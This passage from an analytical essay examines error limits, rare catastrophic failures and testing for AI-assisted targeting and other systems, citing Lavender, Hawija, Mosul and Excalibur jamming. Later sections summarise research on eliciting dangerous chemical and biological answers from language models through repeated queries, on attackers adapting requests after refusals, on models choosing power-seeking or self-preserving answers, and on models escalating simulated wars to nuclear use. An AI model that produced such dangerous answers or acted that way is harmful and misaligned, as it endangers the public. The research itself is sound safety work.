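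These arguments are plausible, but none is supported by data showing fewer civilian deaths. The best evidence is that the technology can do things that would help. At Barisha, software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and similar software could be used to look for children in a courtyard. Before the strike on Minab, a program that compared new satellite images with old target records might have flagged the school. Automation could also trace the phones of everyone known to live in a building, which Israeli officers did not have time to do for each target.

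Whether AI-assisted targeting protects anyone depends on how commanders use the time it saves. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

Two attacks on the same man suggest that policy can matter more than technology. In 2014, the Israeli military telephoned neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and dropped a small warning projectile before bombing his home, and nobody died. In October 2023, it bombed the house he was visiting without warning, using a guided one-ton bomb, and killed him and 20 members of his family. Nothing in Kingsley's account indicates that the military misidentified him or bombed the wrong place.

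B.'s comparison with human judgement also omits the option of not striking. He said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and analysts could not have investigated tens of thousands of them by hand. Without Lavender, the air force would probably never have attacked many of these people at home. For them, the relevant comparison is between a strike with a 10 percent chance of a wrong target and no strike.

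The same problem can arise even when software makes each strike safer. In Somalia, with 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 58 percent to keep the total at 25.

### Language models in simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also tested language models in invented military crises. The models played the governments of eight fictional countries and chose from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

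The experiment measures what a model chooses when nobody can overrule it. It does not measure how often the model mistakes a civilian for a soldier, since the simulation contains no real people to identify. It also differs from the tasks that Lavender and Maven performed. Lavender scored people using surveillance data, according to Abraham's sources. Maven's early software detected objects in images. Commanders, lawyers and analysts also work with fielded systems, and may correct a bad recommendation or approve it in 20 seconds. The models in the experiment are now several generations old.

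Researchers could simulate targeting more closely by giving a model and a group of analysts the same case files, some about militants and some about civilians, while knowing which are which. The researchers could then count the model's wrong recommendations, record how many people each would have killed, and compare how many of these errors the analysts caught when given 20 seconds and when given an hour.

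## Limiting rare, very large errors

An error rate such as Lavender's reported 10 percent does not limit how bad the worst case can be, and neither does a strict CE90. Even a strike that hits its target exactly can kill dozens of people whom nobody expected to be in danger. Limiting these rare cases requires separate safeguards, because such figures hardly change when the rare cases get worse.

### Two bad shots in a hundred

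Suppose a guided bomb's impacts follow a circular normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres in each direction. Suppose also that 2 percent of the bombs have a fault, such as a jammed fin, that raises their standard deviation to 100 metres.

| Measure | No faulty bombs | 2 percent faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent radius | 5.9 metres | 6.0 metres |
| 90 percent radius | 10.7 metres | 11.2 metres |
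| 99 percent radius | 15 metres | 118 metres |
| Average miss in the worst 1 percent | 17 metres | 178 metres |

With the faulty bombs included, the share of impacts more than r metres from the aimpoint is 0.98 × exp(−r²/50) + 0.02 × exp(−r²/20,000). The first term, for the sound bombs, is almost zero beyond 20 metres, so nearly every longer miss comes from a faulty bomb. The 1 percent of bombs that land outside the 99 percent radius are therefore half of the faulty ones.

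About 18 in 1,000 bombs would miss by more than 50 metres. An analyst who knew only that CE90 was 11.2 metres, and who assumed a single normal distribution, would expect practically none to miss by that much and 99 percent to land within 16 metres.

A second limit would address this problem, for instance that no more than one bomb in 1,000 may miss by over 50 metres. To meet it, the manufacturer would have to reduce the share of faulty bombs from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. A stricter CE90 would not solve the problem, because the manufacturer could reduce the CE90 to 9 metres by improving the other bombs without fixing the fault.

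### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s took off to bomb a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State made car bombs. The bombs hit as planned just after midnight, although the heaviest one failed to explode. Explosives stored in the factory then blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding district.

The fullest account comes from a Dutch committee of inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). American planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs. The estimate for that plan was "high" at Level 5, and the campaign's casualty cut-off was zero. They then switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs with casings that produce fewer fragments. The new estimate was "low", with one civilian casualty by day (the factory's guard) and none at night. The plan called for a strike at 9 p.m., but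 the Dutch officers who had to accept the mission objected that people go outside to cool off at that hour and had it moved to around midnight.

In an addendum, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) put the civilian death toll at 70 or more. Its main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. It also concluded that the Dutch and American militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone as well as working there. The population was larger than usual because displaced families had moved in. The committee found that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk, since he had limited intelligence and a residential area was nearby.

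The number of deaths is disputed. According to the Sorgdrager committee, US Central Command recorded 70 civilian deaths as "more likely than not". In November 2019, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that the figure of about 70 included Islamic State fighters, but the American records did not support this. The Intercept (2022) cites a count of at least 85 civilians by the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Utrecht University. Kati Piri, a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament, used that figure in a 2026 debate. The exact number will probably remain unknown, because nobody knows how many displaced people were sleeping in the workshops.

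Estimates of the damage differ even more. A report co-written by Airwars gives 400 to 500 damaged buildings, while the count with 85 deaths also lists 1,200 damaged businesses and 6,000 damaged homes. Some of that gap may come from how each group defined damage.

### Could anyone have predicted the explosion?

In emails that The Intercept quotes, Central Command's chief of targets defended his staff's estimate for a strike on a bomb factory by pointing out that the US method left out secondary explosions. He called the estimate "perfectly accurate" and wrote that secondary effects were "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". He may well have been right by the rules of the method, but leaving out secondary explosions is a serious weakness in a method used to estimate the harm from bombing such a target.

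Central Command's representatives told the Sorgdrager committee that Hawija was an outlier. They said that strikes on a very large number of bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan had not caused secondary explosions on that scale, and that they had no information indicating that so much explosive material was at Hawija. The pilots were also surprised, because they expected the Islamic State to disperse its explosives.

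Even so, planners knew the factory held explosives. The target documents listed about six detections of homemade explosives in April and May but gave no quantities. The CIA had noted the potential for collateral damage to the residential neighbourhood next door, but the Dutch officers never saw its comment. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that planners may be unable to calculate a secondary explosion but can work out its general magnitude.

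The physics of blast supports her, because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A planner who misjudges the amount by a factor of ten therefore misjudges the distance by a factor of only about 2.2. A Dutch government email written after the strike put the stored explosives at more than 18,000 kilograms. A typical 500-pound bomb contains about 87 kilograms, so the blast from the stored explosives would have reached about six times as far. A guess of 2,000 kilograms would still have given a distance nearly three times that of the bomb, a strong warning when people live nearby.

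Nobody seems to have made such a guess beforehand. In 2020, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the possible secondary explosions before the strike. The Sorgdrager committee found no sign of this assessment. The two Dutch officers who might have been those experts said they had not made one. Central Command said it normally used such specialists only for sensitive targets such as chemical plants.

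A better estimate might not have stopped the strike. Jumaa Inad, a former Iraqi defence minister who commanded troops in a neighbouring province at the time, told the committee that he would have approved it even if he had foreseen the outcome, because the factory was so important. But with a better estimate, someone would have had to weigh dozens of deaths against destroying the factory, which nobody had to do when the estimate was zero.

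Suppose planners had estimated a one-in-100 chance of an explosion on this scale that killed 70 people. The expected number of deaths would be 0.7, which the Level 5 formula rounds up to 1. That is above the cut-off of zero, so the decision would have gone to a higher authority.

If analysts round every fraction up, any chance of a death, however small, produces an estimate of at least 1. A cut-off of zero therefore works only if analysts leave small chances out of the calculation. A force that counts them needs a separate limit for rare disasters, or nearly every strike will need approval at the highest level.

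The Dutch record in the campaign shows that one event can cause most of the harm. According to figures the minister gave parliament in 2019, Dutch aircraft used weapons about 2,100 times and harmed civilians on three missions. Of the roughly 74 deaths she reported, about 70 were at Hawija and four in Mosul. On these figures, the 99th percentile of civilian deaths per strike is zero. The military probably missed some deaths in other strikes, but Hawija would still dominate the total unless the military missed a great many.

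### Mosul, March 2017

The strike on two snipers in west Mosul, which killed more than 100 people, had a similar cause. The American investigation found that the commander expected the 500-pound bomb, which had a delayed fuse, to affect only the second floor (Isler, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*). A later engineering analysis agreed, finding that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building.

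The whole building collapsed, killing 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more in the house next door. Witnesses and the media reported another 36 people who may have been there, but the investigators could not determine what had happened to them. Isler publishes no pre-strike casualty estimate, but any estimate would presumably have been at or near zero because the commander did not know about the civilians.

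The investigators blamed explosives that the Islamic State had placed in the building. They found residues the bomb could not have left, and a crater at the back of the building although the bomb had entered at the front. They calculated that the planted explosives weighed more than four times as much as the bomb's explosive, which would put them at 350 kilograms or more.

The main dispute is about whether the coalition should have known about the civilians and the explosives. Isler concludes that the commander could not have predicted either. Iraqi troops had watched the building for three days without seeing anyone go in. KPBS's *Pentagon Blames 'Secondary Explosion' In Strike That Killed Civilians In Mosul* (2017) reported that rights groups accused the coalition of taking inadequate precautions. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* treats the strike as one sign of a systemic problem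 in the US military, which puts more resources into identifying fighters than into locating civilians.

Both sides could be right. This commander may have had no way of knowing what was in the building, but the organisation could still have known that some buildings in a besieged city hold hidden families and some hold explosives. The bomb was the sixth of 81 that the coalition used to support Iraqi troops that day. Any one building is very unlikely to hold both, but over that many strikes, hitting one that does becomes a real possibility.

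The risk also depends on whether the two dangers tend to occur together. Suppose that 5 percent of buildings shelter a large group and 5 percent contain planted explosives. If the two are unrelated, both are present in 0.25 percent of buildings. But people driven from their homes crowd into the few places left, often in the same streets that fighters have prepared for defence. If 20 percent of the buildings with explosives also shelter a large group, both are present in 1 percent of buildings. An analyst who multiplied the two original percentages would underestimate that share by a factor of four.

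### A limit for each level of harm

A frequency-consequence curve shows, for each N, the probability of an event that kills at least N people. Engineers use such curves for dams, chemical plants and other installations where a single accident can kill many people. Whoever sets the limit draws it as a second line, and the system passes only if its entire curve is below that line.

The table compares two invented types of strike. Type A has a 10 percent chance of killing one civilian. Type B has a 0.1 percent chance of killing 100. Both types average 0.1 civilian deaths per strike.

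| Deaths | Limit on probability | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 20 percent | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| At least 10 | 0.2 percent | 0 | 0.1 percent |
| At least 100 | 0.002 percent | 0 | 0.1 percent |

Type A meets all the limits. Type B meets those in the table's first two rows but exceeds the one in the third by a factor of 50, even though it is a hundred times less likely than Type A to kill anyone.

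The slope of the limit is a moral choice. In this table, an event ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, whereas a more lenient slope would only require it to be ten times as rare. Under the steeper limit, one disaster that kills 100 people counts as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. One reason for this is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or wipe out a whole community. But a death in a small accident is as great a loss as a death in a disaster, and money spent on preventing a rare disaster might save more people elsewhere. The average number of deaths needs to be shown alongside the curve so that this tradeoff remains visible.

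A curve for single strikes, like the casualty cut-off, does not limit the total across a campaign. If each strike has a 0.002 percent chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent strikes is about 2 percent, so a campaign needs its own curve.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average outcome in the worst X% of cases, for a chosen X. Unlike a percentile, it reflects how bad those cases are. The bottom row of the bomb table is an example.

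In an invented campaign of 1,000 strikes, 980 kill no civilians, 15 kill one each, four kill five each, and one kills 70. The worst 1 percent is ten strikes, with 70 + 4 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 95 deaths, so the conditional value at risk, which is the average of those ten, is 9.5 deaths per strike. If the worst strike killed 700 people instead of 70, the tenth-worst would still kill one, but the average of the ten would rise to 72.5.

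This sensitivity is both the reason to use the measure and its main weakness. If the strike that killed 70 had happened to go well, the ten worst strikes would have averaged 2.6 deaths, and the campaign would have looked almost four times safer even though its planners, weapons and rules were the same. An army or developer that calculates this figure from its own record should therefore add plausible disasters that have not yet happened. Before June 2015, for example, a calculation covering strikes on bomb factories would have needed to include a hypothetical disaster like the one at Hawija.

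A frequency-consequence curve is better for writing a limit because it specifies the acceptable frequency for each level of harm, while conditional value at risk is better for comparing two designs because it gives a single number. Both require a separate estimate of the tail.

### Limits for rockets and test ranges

US authorities already set numerical limits on the harm that rockets and missiles may do to the public in peacetime. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, adopted the limits below in 2020, though later amendments may have changed the figures. These limits do not cover people in aircraft or staff at neighbouring launch sites, for whom the FAA set separate limits.

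| What the FAA limited | Figure for each launch |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public as a whole | 0.0001, or one in 10,000 launches |
| Any one person's chance of becoming a casualty | One in a million |
| Expected casualties if a foreseeable failure occurs | 0.001, unless the operator can abort the flight or has shown that the vehicle is reliable enough |

The Range Commanders Council, which writes common standards for US military test ranges, used the same first two figures for the public in the 2020 edition of its RCC 321 standard. The standard also covers catastrophes, using the probability of each number of casualties, as a frequency-consequence curve does.

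The limit for the public as a whole closes the gap in the earlier example of 20 people at the edge of a hazard area. The limit for one person protects someone who lives under the flight path.

The third limit covers rare failures by capping the number of casualties expected if a failure occurs. Suppose a rocket has a 1 percent chance of failing over a town, and such a failure would cause 0.005 casualties on average. The expected number for the launch is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which is half the limit for the public. But the expected number given a failure is 0.005, which is five times the third limit. The operator must then be able to destroy the rocket in flight or show that it is reliable enough.

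This rule prevents an operator from passing by assuming that failures are rare. The probability of failure is usually the number people know least about, particularly for a new vehicle. AI developers have the same difficulty and could adopt the same rule. If a failure of the hospital's dosing program could harm 500 patients before anybody noticed, the hospital should have a way to switch the program off quickly, however unlikely the developer thinks that failure is.

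The third limit is still an average. A failure with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing 100 casualties just meets it, because the expected number of casualties is 0.001. An authority worried about disasters therefore needs the curve as well.

These figures cannot be applied directly to AI, because each applies to a single launch on a known route over a population that analysts can count.

### Many copies of one model

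The calculations for repeated use have so far mostly assumed that errors are independent. This is a poor assumption for AI, because many copies of a program can run the same model. If one copy misreads a certain kind of record, the others will too.

Suppose that hospitals use the dosing program n = 10,000 times a day and that each use has a probability p = 1 percent of error, far above the limit in the earlier example. The average is 100 errors a day. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

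n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two uses. If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 10. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 101 and the standard deviation is about 100. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by comparing pairs of prescriptions, but it has a large effect because 10,000 uses contain about 50 million pairs.

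Correlated errors do not average out as the number of uses grows. At a million uses a day, the average is 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 100, or 1 percent of the average. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10,000, as large as the average.

The correlation alone still leaves the worst day unknown. In the table, the second and third patterns both have a correlation of about 0.01.

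| How errors occur in 10,000 uses a day | Average per day | Standard deviation | Typical worst day in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 1 percent | 100 | 10 | 125 |
| At 2 percent on half of all days, and never on the others | 100 | 100 | 230 |
| At 0.9 percent on 99 days in 100, and 11 percent on the other day | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |

The third pattern could result from an occasional software update that makes the program confuse two units of measurement. It is the most dangerous because harm can grow faster than the number of errors. If pharmacists can catch and correct 250 errors a day, they would usually catch every error in the first two patterns, but in the third they would miss about 850 on the bad day.

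Human errors are not fully independent, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and get tired on the same night shifts. But 1,000 pharmacists rarely start making the same new mistake on the same morning. A developer that compares only the average error rates of its program and of pharmacists will miss this difference.

In targeting systems too, a single failure can cause many errors at once. For example, the loss of phone reception across Gaza could have made the Israeli model's occupancy estimates too low for every neighbourhood on the same day.

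Several controls reduce the number of errors on the worst day without changing the average error rate much. The developer can send each update to a few wards before the rest. Hospitals can also set the program to stop automatically once staff have confirmed 150 errors in a day. On the bad day in the third pattern, the 150th error would come after about 1,400 of the day's 10,000 uses. The automatic stop works only if staff discover errors within hours. It would come too late for an overdose that damages a patient's kidneys over several weeks, so the developer would have to rely mostly on gradual release to limit errors of that kind.

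A second model that checks the first catches fewer of its errors if both learned from the same data, so the hospital should measure how often both are wrong about the same case. Suppose each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000, but if the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in one case in 200.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

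All these limits need an estimate of how often rare failures happen, but the failures may be too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to estimate that frequency from near misses. They used language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, so a model that refuses a dangerous request at first may answer it on the thousandth attempt.

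The method starts with the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour, which the researchers call the elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved on a single try. Measuring the probability distinguishes a query that triggers the behaviour one time in a thousand from one that triggers it one time in a billion, even if the model behaved well when each was tried.

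The researchers then look only at the worst queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

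Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the worst 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst 0.1 percent have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Extending the straight line assumes that the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

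| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.2 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 percent |

The first two rows come from the test and the rest from the line. A user who finds the query with a 1.7 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer can repeat it or share it with others. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 81 percent.

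Many low-risk queries can add up to a similar risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it separately from the risk of the worst query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. For comparison, they also tested a method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

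| Forecast | Typical error of the new method | Typical error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries that often produce the behaviour | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

These factors are converted from the average errors that the researchers report on a logarithmic scale. A few very bad forecasts account for much of the factor of 50. For the worst query, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, that share rose to 86 percent.

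The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The new method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell-shaped curve. The curve did badly because most of the data behind it came from ordinary cases, which was also the problem for the analyst who knew only CE90. A developer that relied on the new method's forecast alone would still underestimate the risk about a third of the time.

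The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test. They sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they forecast whether any of thousands of instructions that adapt a model for a particular job would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. These forecasts were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it is doing real work.

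The experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, to sets that the researchers could still check. A popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but they have not tested this, and the models they used are now several generations old.

The forecasts also rely on the assumption that queries after release resemble those in the test. Attackers deliberately violate this assumption by studying a model's refusals and changing their requests. The forecasts measure only how likely a behaviour is, so a developer would still have to estimate its harm before plotting it on a frequency-consequence curve.

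The faulty bombs show another way the forecast can fail. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that always defeats the model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing none of that type. The ten worst queries in the test would then all be ordinary, and a line through them would forecast only ordinary failures. The developer would see no sign of the rare type in the data, just as the many bomb factories that had not exploded like the one in Hawija gave no sign that one could.

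The forecast is therefore more useful for refusing a release than for approving one. If the line reaches an unacceptable risk at the expected number of queries, the developer has good reason to fix the model before release. If it doesn't, the developer still needs to search for unusual types of failure and limit the damage each could do. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release, which would let a developer update the line with real queries and stop before the forecast risk becomes too high.

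## Testing before deployment and allowing for changed conditions

Forecasts of rare failures, like ordinary test results, are reliable only if a system faces the same kinds of cases in use as in testing. The cases often differ in practice because the ground is harder than at the test range, an enemy jams the signal, or it snows. Even when the cases match, showing that a system meets a strict error limit takes more trials than most developers can run.

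### How many trials a limit demands

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its uses. Its chance of getting through one trial without failing is 1 − p, so its chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. To claim 95 percent confidence, a tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect record:

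(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Testers can allow a failure or two if they run more trials, but they have to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before they start.

| Limit on failures | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
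| 10 percent | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate at the limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passed is good. Suppose developers submit 100 programs, of which 90 fail in 1 percent of uses and 10 almost never fail. If each program gets 299 trials, four or five of the 90 will pass by luck, along with the 10 good ones. So nearly a third of the programs that pass will have a failure rate of 1 percent.

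The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A program that fails in half a percent of uses, half the limit, completes 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Its developer will be tempted to make a small change and try again. But a program that fails in 1 percent of uses has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even if none of the changes improves it. Whoever enforces the threshold should therefore count every attempt and require new test cases each time.

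### Limits too low to test

The error budget for the hospital's dosing program left the program itself a limit of 5 dangerous overdoses per million prescriptions. Showing by testing alone that the program meets this limit would take about 600,000 prescriptions without a dangerous overdose. If pharmacists spent five minutes checking each one, they would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Any substantial change to the program would mean repeating the tests.

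*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists failure limits from other fields. For safety parts that operate only occasionally, the strictest international grade allows one failure in 10,000 uses, which a manufacturer could show with about 30,000 trials. Road vehicles should fail no more than once in 100 million driving hours. Showing that would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. For key aircraft components, the limit is one failure in a billion flight hours.

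Engineers can't test a new design for that long before selling it, so they combine tests with other evidence, such as physical models and safeguards that fail independently. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testers can support each safeguard's figure with about 3,000 trials. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about 3 million, so it depends on an argument that the failures are independent. That argument is weak for two AI models that learned from the same data.

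Extrapolating from near misses, as Jones and colleagues did with language models, also replaces trials with an assumption. Very low limits can still be useful, but a developer that claims one failure in a million after 3,000 trials has shown only one in 1,000 by testing. It should set out the rest of its case so that others can challenge it.

### Trials that resemble real use

Results within a single test may not be independent. Suppose a tester has 300 images of tanks taken from 30 videos, 10 from each. A program that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. If the correlation between frames of the same video is 0.8, the 300 images are equivalent to about 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 37 independent ones. A perfect score would then support an upper limit of about 8 percent on the error rate, but a tester who treated all 300 images as independent would claim 1 percent.

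Trials also have to be representative, and Goldman and Tsotsos argue that tests of image recognition almost never are. Part of their case is that a camera with 1,200 by 1,200 pixels could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, so even a billion test images would cover a negligible share. This point is weaker than it looks, because if a tester could draw images at random from everything the program will ever see, 299 of them would be enough for a 1 percent limit, however many there were to draw from.

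Goldman and Tsotsos argue more convincingly that nobody draws images at random. Developers usually choose categories and then fill them with whatever search engines or photographers supply, so pictures that are easy to find, well lit or recent turn up too often. Adding more images from the same sources reduces random error but not the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos cite research in which well-known image classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even though the researchers had collected the images in the same way as the originals.

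Hospitals can be an exception, because all the X-rays a hospital takes in one year will be close to a random sample of the next year's, as long as its patients and equipment don't change much. It could also test the dosing program on prescriptions drawn at random from last year's records. The result would apply to that hospital but not necessarily to another nearby. An army can't test this way before a war, because it has no cases from that war to sample.

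Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on test scores. A model that recognises ships by the water around them may score well, but it will miss a ship in dry dock. Checking how a model decides is worthwhile, but it can't replace trials. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of research on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) note that people often cannot tell how these models reach their decisions.

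### Harder ground than the tables assume

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. For example, the hazard tables in the 2015 damage method assumed rolling ground and soft soil, but a planner might use them for a strike on flat, open ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that deserts, jungles and hard soil might also change a weapon's effects. By 2015, American forces had spent most of the previous 14 years fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where open ground and hard, dry soil are common.

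The Joint Chiefs told commanders to consider the terrain, but the public text gives no figure for adjusting the radius. If the table gives 200 metres and flat ground adds a quarter, the true radius is 250 metres and the area at risk is 56 percent larger. An analyst who follows the table would then rate a strike near a house 220 metres away as "low", even though the house is inside the true radius. The rounding and worst-case assumptions in the tables may offset some of this error, but nobody outside the military can check how much.

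A safer rule would add a fixed margin on flat or hard ground and let analysts remove it only after showing that the site matched the table's assumptions. With only a general warning, a commander who is short of time will probably use the table's number unchanged.

### GPS jamming in Ukraine

Unlike terrain, an enemy reacts to the weapons used against it. Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself with GPS and an inertial unit, which estimates the shell's position from its own movements. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that a new version of the shell was 97 percent reliable in its initial operational test, against a requirement of 90 percent, and accurate to within 10 metres. The Army ordered 757 of them in June 2014. A soldier who had fired the shell in combat put its success rate at 92 percent, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny's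 GPS-guided Excalibur artillery round deemed 'amazingly accurate' by troop*.

In Ukraine, Russian forces jammed the GPS signal that guides Excalibur artillery shells. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote in a statement to Congress that Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent after six weeks. Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) reproduces part of the statement. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* describes a confidential evaluation, based on direct visual observation, in which the rate fell from more than 50 percent to below 10 percent over a few months. Ukrainian officials said that the United States then stopped sending the shells.

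| Source | Setting | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Initial operational test | Reliability | 97 percent |
| U.S. Army | One soldier's combat experience | Hit or affected the target | 92 percent |
| Isegoria | Ukraine, before and after jamming | Hit the target | 70 percent, then 6 percent |
| TurDef | Ukraine, before and after jamming | Hit the target | Over 50 percent, then under 10 percent |

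These figures don't all measure the same thing. A shell can be reliable, meaning all its parts work, and still miss, so the fall from 97 percent to 6 percent exaggerates the change. The two accounts from Ukraine also give different starting rates and speeds of decline, but in both, jamming made most of the shells miss. A crew needs an average of between one and two shells per hit at a 70 percent hit rate, and about 17 at 6 percent.

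The other 16 shells still land somewhere, and an analyst using the 2015 damage method could have badly underestimated the area at risk. The method assumed that guidance systems work as designed, so a hazard area based on an unjammed Excalibur's total error would have been far too small for a jammed one. Jamming can also affect every shell in the area at once, so the errors are strongly correlated. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal says that jamming also affected the rockets Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launchers, and that Russia's success might give China and Iran a blueprint.

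Patt estimated that a new weapon performs at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If that is even roughly right, the conditions covered by a two-month test programme may no longer exist when it ends.

If a system will face an adversary, its error limit should apply to the worst condition that the adversary could plausibly bring about. A system that copes well in nine kinds of conditions and badly in a tenth would meet the tenth only some of the time by chance, but an enemy who learns of the weakness will try to create that condition every time. The average over all ten conditions is then a poor guide to how the system will perform.

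### Target recognition outside its test conditions

In December 2021, Defense One reported a US Air Force general's account of an experimental program that looked for missiles in sensor data. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, rather than the assumed 90 percent. It also assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, so users could not tell from the confidence scores that it was failing.

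Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Project Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Snow is easy to foresee, so the drop was mainly due to a gap in preparation.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since both cases, so neither figure shows how well a system built in 2026 copes with snow or a new camera angle. The review by Cools and Maathuis has the same limitation, because its 45 articles date from 2013 to 2023. Cools and Maathuis report that recognition models were "brittle", meaning that they struggled with tasks only slightly different from those they had learned. They also report that nobody can fully assure an autonomous weapon's reliability, partly because its subsystems interact unpredictably. Better recognition models wouldn't remove this second problem, because two parts that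 each pass their own tests can still fail together.

Newer weapons rely more on target recognition, partly because of jamming. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone from early 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link. It also describes the drones Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the target groups, but the drones could correct their course and pick out targets by camera after losing the signal.

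A drone that doesn't need a radio link is much harder to stop by jamming, but it depends on what its camera sees, so the main concerns become snow, smoke, decoys and camouflage. Just Security's account describes what these drones can do but gives no error rates by weather or terrain, so it doesn't show whether recognition in 2025 was robust enough to meet any particular error limit.

### When only the mix changes

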